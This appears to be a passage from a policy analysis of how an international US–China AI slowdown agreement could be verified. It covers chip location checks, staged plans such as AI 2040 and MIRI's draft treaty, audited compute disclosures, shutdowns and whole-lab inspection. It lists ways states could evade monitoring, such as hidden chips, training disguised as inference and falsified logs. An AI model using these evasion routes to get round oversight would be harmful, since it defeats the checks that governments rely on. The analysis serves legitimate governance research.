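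A treaty body could reduce this dependence by running its own location servers. It would need only accurate clocks, secure sites and a way to check each chip's signature, and would not have to collect activity readings. Both sides would still have to trust the key inside the chip. China would also need an equivalent system for its own chips, which Fleet Intelligence does not cover.

Even then, the system would work better against smugglers than against states. A smuggling ring needs buyers, and location checks could make its chips riskier to handle or cut them off from NVIDIA's support. A government that has acquired chips for a secret site can keep them offline and accept that they will show up as missing. The Verifier would learn that the chips had disappeared, which is useful for estimating hidden compute, but not where they were or how they were being used.

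Chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received permission from a trusted server. Even a state would then lose the use of its chips if it cut them off from the server. Whoever controlled the server could also shut down another country's data centres. China accused NVIDIA of having this power, which NVIDIA denied.

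## Staged plans and the dispute over what to deploy first

Taps, caps, recomputation and location checks each cover part of an agreement and will be ready at different times, so several groups have written plans that introduce them in stages. Nobody has tried these plans, and the evidence for them is expert judgement and written scenarios. Planners can use these to find a missing step, but not to show that the other steps would work.

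### Plan A: inference first, training later

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, AI smarter than people in every way, and the world delays it until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The forecasters call this a recommendation, not a prediction. They wrote it as a story because they think most policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

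Plan A starts with inference-only verification and adds verified training later. In the first stage, the parties would remove the backend network from declared data centres. They would then use bandwidth caps, memory wipes, taps and recomputation to limit the remaining work to a list of approved models and inference programs.

There are good practical reasons to start with inference. The claim is narrower, since the Verifier checks only whether a job used approved weights and code, whereas enforcing a limit on training requires adding up operations across many jobs. Inference also produces much less traffic, so a few cheap taps at the edge of a site can record all of it. Taps on the backend still face unsolved problems with weak light and striped links. Cankaya recommends that pilots begin with an inference-only retrofit. Customers would keep the services they already use during this stage.

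The taps have a political drawback even if they work. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that governments could read almost everything people ask of AI. By its account, Plan A would let computing power equal to 100,000 H100s serve consumers worldwide with a firm promise to keep no records, and 100 million with a partial promise. Up to 100 billion would run with no promise. The forecasters replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share were private, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives.

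### How much compute stays hidden

Every plan depends on how many chips remain outside it. Plan A estimates that an agreement could keep the unmonitored share of the world's compute as low as 0.1%, the optimistic end of its 80% confidence interval. If the world has the equivalent of 15 million H100s, the figure Cankaya used to estimate tap costs, 0.1% is 15,000. Running together at a third of full speed, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

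Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* assumes that 5% of chips are hidden, which would be 750,000 chips if the same share were hidden worldwide. He adds that intelligence agencies' counts of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15%. He thinks chips should be easier to count than missiles.

Smuggling makes Plan A's best case of 0.1% look hard to reach. Smugglers may have taken 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If each equalled an H100, they would make up 3% of the world total, 30 times Plan A's best case. An agreement could bring many of these chips under monitoring by letting states declare them without penalty. Without such an amnesty, a government would have to admit to smuggling to comply.

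New production could shrink the hidden share of the world's chips even if no hidden chips were found. If 750,000 chips stayed hidden while growth in the declared stock brought the world total to 100 million, the hidden share would fall from 5% to 0.75%, but the hidden chips could still do as much work as before.

### MIRI's draft: lower limits and monitored facilities

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers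 trained over the internet, would have needed approval.

Limits this low are hard to check. Three GB300 racks at a third of full speed would pass 10^24 in about 32 days, and one rack would pass 10^22 in 23 hours. Three racks hold 216 GPUs, or 0.2% of a cluster of 100,000, too few for a site-wide power meter to detect. The coalition would therefore locate existing chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Governments would find chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence and "challenge inspections", which let one state demand access to a suspicious site in another.

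A low limit also makes very small hidden sites less dangerous. Sixteen H100s running at a third of full speed would take nearly six years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about three weeks, but the draft forbids runs of that size only if they are unapproved, and such runs fall far short of the leading models.

Plan A and the MIRI draft have different goals, but both begin chip monitoring by checking whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. The MIRI draft also restricts research, because better algorithms and data would otherwise let developers build more capable models every year within a fixed limit on operations. Taps and meters cannot detect new ideas, so Scher and colleagues would rely on legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers. This makes the research restrictions the hardest part of the draft to verify between states.

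They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but accept that the political will does not exist. They also concede that verification could leak secrets, that industry would bear heavy costs and that the United States would give up its lead. They estimate that lead at around six months over the nearest Chinese company, so they think a pause by one country would achieve little.

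### Company records first

Another proposal starts with accounting. Under "verified compute allocation disclosures", AI companies would regularly publish how they divide their computing power, and outside auditors would check the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure:

1. The company logs every piece of work, with the GPU-hours it used, the type of chip, who started it and other details that depend on the kind of work.
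2. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the work into serving customers, research that makes models more capable, other research and so on. The company also estimates idle time.
3. It publishes the shares, for example every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it labelled as not advancing capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

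In the proposal's example, a company that now spends 66% of its compute on improving its models would cut this to 20% and use 51% to serve customers. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, by about a year. They consider a year too short to prevent disaster and would use it to set up either Plan A or MIRI's agreement. Both men also helped to write Plan A, so the disclosures are better seen as an earlier step than as a rival plan, and the proposals do not independently support one another.

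By the sampling rule, if the company picks 30 project descriptions at random in proportion to compute and all are honest, readers can be 95% confident that it has mislabelled at most about 10% of the compute in that category. A year of reports would provide 780 descriptions and lower that limit to about 0.4%. Both figures assume that readers can tell from a description whether a project makes models more capable, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of such work.

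They also argue that the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%, which would still be a large cut from 66%. But in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, 6% is 6,000, more than enough for a forbidden run. Auditors could therefore use disclosures to confirm a broad shift in spending, but not to rule out a single forbidden run.

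In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost every plan short of switching off the chips needs verified records of how compute is allocated, because a company can break any rule on compute that auditors do not see. Even a rule that seems unrelated to compute, such as a delay before staff may use a new model, requires an inventory of all compute so that auditors can check that no machine is running the model early.

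Compute totals are not enough for verification between rival states. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that a Verifier can learn little about covert development from coarse figures, such as the split between training and inference. Company records are also only the Prover's own account unless taps or inspectors confirm them. But states could start collecting these records soon. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things states could verify then or in the near future.

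### Should inference-only verification come first?

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, objects to the growing focus on inference and warns against staking all or most technical and political effort on one approach. She does not dismiss inference-only verification or propose starting with training instead. She notes that training verification is arguably harder but would let some training continue.

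The research timeline supports her argument. A deployable proof of concept for a system that proves whole training runs would take about 36 months, by its designers' estimate. If that work starts only once inference checks are in place, the parties may wait three years for a way to resume training under agreed limits. Companies would press for exceptions during the wait, and a state that had accepted a one-year pause might leave the agreement.

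A deeper problem is that inference and training are becoming harder to distinguish. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord notes that developers can use the growing amount of inference compute either to give customers better answers or as part of a more complex training programme inside the laboratory. The chips do similar work in both cases. If a state ran a reinforcement-learning campaign like the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* and moved only the weight updates to a hidden site, roughly four fifths of the GPUs could stay in declared data centres and run inference.

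An approved-model list restricts this, because the model in training changes constantly and each new version would be missing from the list. Clymer thinks the list is not enough by itself if reruns leave part of the traffic unexplained. He would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if the Verifier achieved at least one of the following:

- account for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory;
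- wipe the memory every few minutes;
- reduce the unexplained share of outputs below 0.01%, from about 1% in current prototypes.

He expects developers would need at least a year to find training methods that got around any one of these measures, if they could do it at all. This assumes humans do the research. If AI systems can already invent algorithms quickly, he sees no fundamental reason why the measures would hold.

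Lifland raises a related objection to any pause that covers only training runs. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and the unused discoveries would build up. Progress could come in a sudden burst when training resumed, or another country could steal the methods before then. Inference-only verification has this weakness unless the parties also limit experiments, which again requires knowing what research chips are doing.

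Inference checks will still be ready first. They need less equipment and have a clearer test for compliance, so an agreement in the next few years would probably have to start with them. Lui's warning matters more for funding, because funding only inference checks would leave the parties in a pause with no agreed way to end it. Funding work on measuring training now would make that pause shorter.

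### A crude shutdown as a stopgap

States could stop AI development before any of these tools exist by switching off data centres. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to work this way. Inspectors and satellites would confirm the shutdown, and better tools would later let the data centres restart. He also thinks that having the tools nearly ready would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely.

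Checking that chips are switched off is easier than checking any claim about what they compute. By Parshall's figures, the 314 H100s that could come within 1% of the EU's threshold in a year draw about 510 kilowatts with cooling. That is a third of 1% of the load of a busy 150-megawatt site, too little for a meter to detect there, but even a billing meter that reports once an hour would clearly show it at a site that is supposed to be shut down. Inspectors can confirm the readings by walking through the halls. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training and data centres, including "national technical means", which need little or no access to the other country.

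The drawback of a shutdown is its cost, which would be about $78 million a day for a site with 200,000 GPUs under Cankaya's assumption about token sales. Hospitals, banks and armies that depend on AI would also demand exemptions, and each exempt site would need the kind of check that the shutdown was meant to avoid.

The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a milder stopgap that keeps existing services running. Companies could temporarily use their chips only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Auditors and whistleblowers would enforce the rule. According to the post, the US government could impose it with almost no preparation because it would apply to companies under American law. The rule would not stop companies from generating training data before it took effect, or their engineers from continuing to make inference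 more efficient.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes a bolder case for low-tech methods, proposing "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and chip readings, could question staff, and could use AI to search the records. Many companies already record employees' screens and log every experiment, so much of the monitoring equipment exists. The inspectors could check whether companies follow rules that no sensor can monitor, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research by themselves.

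Whole-lab inspection would expose far more secrets than a tap and an evaluation room. The article argues that a determined state can steal those secrets anyway, through bribery, hacking or staff who change jobs. This is somewhat convincing for training methods, which many employees know, but less so for customers' records and military work. A government that believes it has a lead will also distinguish between risking theft and giving inspectors access. The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits too, because counting warheads is simpler than judging whether an experiment makes a model more capable. Still, whole-lab inspection could start long before anyone finishes a tap that both sides trust, and it would suit two governments that fear an uncontrolled race more than espionage.

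### An emergency halt within weeks

If a serious accident persuaded the US and Chinese governments to stop large training runs within a month, engineers would not have time to design, build and vet new equipment. The governments would have to verify the halt with satellite and infrared images, electricity records, chipmakers' sales records, and inspectors at known data centres. They could order most large sites to shut down and let a few keep serving existing models.

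At the sites that stayed powered on, staff could unplug the backend cables while inspectors watched. This would disrupt ordinary training but not stop a determined state, because the frontend can carry a lot of data unless its bandwidth is capped. Company logs would help domestic auditors, but a rival state would treat them as a statement of intent, since the company's own government could order it to falsify them. NVIDIA's location software could confirm where a small share of the chips were.

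Inspectors still could not establish what the running chips computed, and nobody could quickly find small hidden sites or machines that share a building with a factory. Military data centres would probably be off limits. Researchers could keep working on algorithms, and companies would still have the data and partly trained models they had saved before the halt. To make resumed training easier to check, inspectors could seal the drives holding those files and collect hash commitments to the files. Both steps need only ordinary equipment.

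The halt probably could not last long on these terms, because each side would see a few unexplained heat sources or power readings in the other country, and a visit would be the only agreed way to resolve them. The halt would mainly allow time for the checks that take a year.

### A US–China agreement in one to two years

With a year's notice, states could install some of the retrofits. Clymer's April 2026 judgements refer to secure installation with one year of preparation:

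| Measure | Ready in a year? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fast links between racks | Yes | The frontend can carry training traffic if nobody caps it |
| Bandwidth caps | Yes | Compressed updates, small models and reinforcement learning |
| Recomputing sampled outputs | Probably | Traffic that reruns cannot fully explain |
| Accounting for the chips' work or memory | Probably | Nobody had demonstrated a robust version |
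| Memory wipes | Perhaps not | Memory that the wipe cannot reach |

Clymer first called it an open question whether any sufficiently strict version was feasible at short notice. In a later note on the same post, he was more optimistic and expected prototypes of some measures within months.

Taps at the edge of each site also fit this timetable, and audited disclosures could set a baseline for each company. The agreement would then cover declared data centres that serve approved models, with most training paused or confined to a few sites with many inspectors.

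Resistance to a state adversary would still be uncertain. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI when people use it and found that commercial technology for 15 of them was already in production. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, so the parties would have to rely on several imperfect checks that fail in different ways.

Some violations would remain very hard to detect. A state could use an approved model for a forbidden purpose, train small additions to it, combine declared inference with hidden training, or run a secret programme on hidden chips. The agreement would slow such a state down and make a large violation riskier, but it could not guarantee that no training was taking place.

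The parties would also need a procedure for handling suspicious findings. Under Plan A, each power could destroy the other's AI chips, but only by losing its own, an arrangement the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. The critique of the plan points out that it has almost no rules for settling disputes without destroying chips. A threat to wreck an economy is not credible as a response to one failed rerun. The forecasters replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present, and that they would welcome a better design. A series of smaller, escalating responses, of the kind Baker and colleagues suggest, would partly solve the problem, but negotiators would still have to decide who judges whether a finding justifies escalation.

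The United States and China would have to cooperate on the equipment before reaching a deal. Almost no one in China was working on the subject in early 2026, but by November American, Chinese and other researchers had written a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. It groups the methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and describes them as differing in maturity. The two countries are still a long way from having engineering teams that can take each other's devices apart, and without those teams a one-year timetable is optimistic.

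### A lasting regime with new chips

A permanent agreement could add security features designed into new chips. If manufacturers began in January 2027, Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that chips with these features would dominate leading AI work between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. A treaty that restricted new data centres, as MIRI's might, would delay this further.

New chips could let training resume. Guarantee processors would measure each run, and taps and sampled recomputation would check the measurements. Cryptographic proofs could replace some reruns when a model is too secret to bring into an evaluation room. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could become one of the tools for verifying limits on the pace of AI. Proofs of large training runs are further off, so the parties should not make the end of a pause depend on them.

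Even then, a fixed limit would weaken over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after five years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10^25 today, more than three times the EU's threshold. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit and check ever smaller runs, or restrict research as the MIRI draft does. Someone would also have to decide when a limit was out of date, and the two sides would often want opposite answers.

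Introducing new chips would not remove existing hidden ones, and states would still worry about flaws planted in the new ones during manufacture. Some uses would probably stay outside any verification regime. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, to face severe political obstacles. A drone that carries its own small model has no data centre to inspect, and an army is unlikely to let a rival examine the drone's chips.
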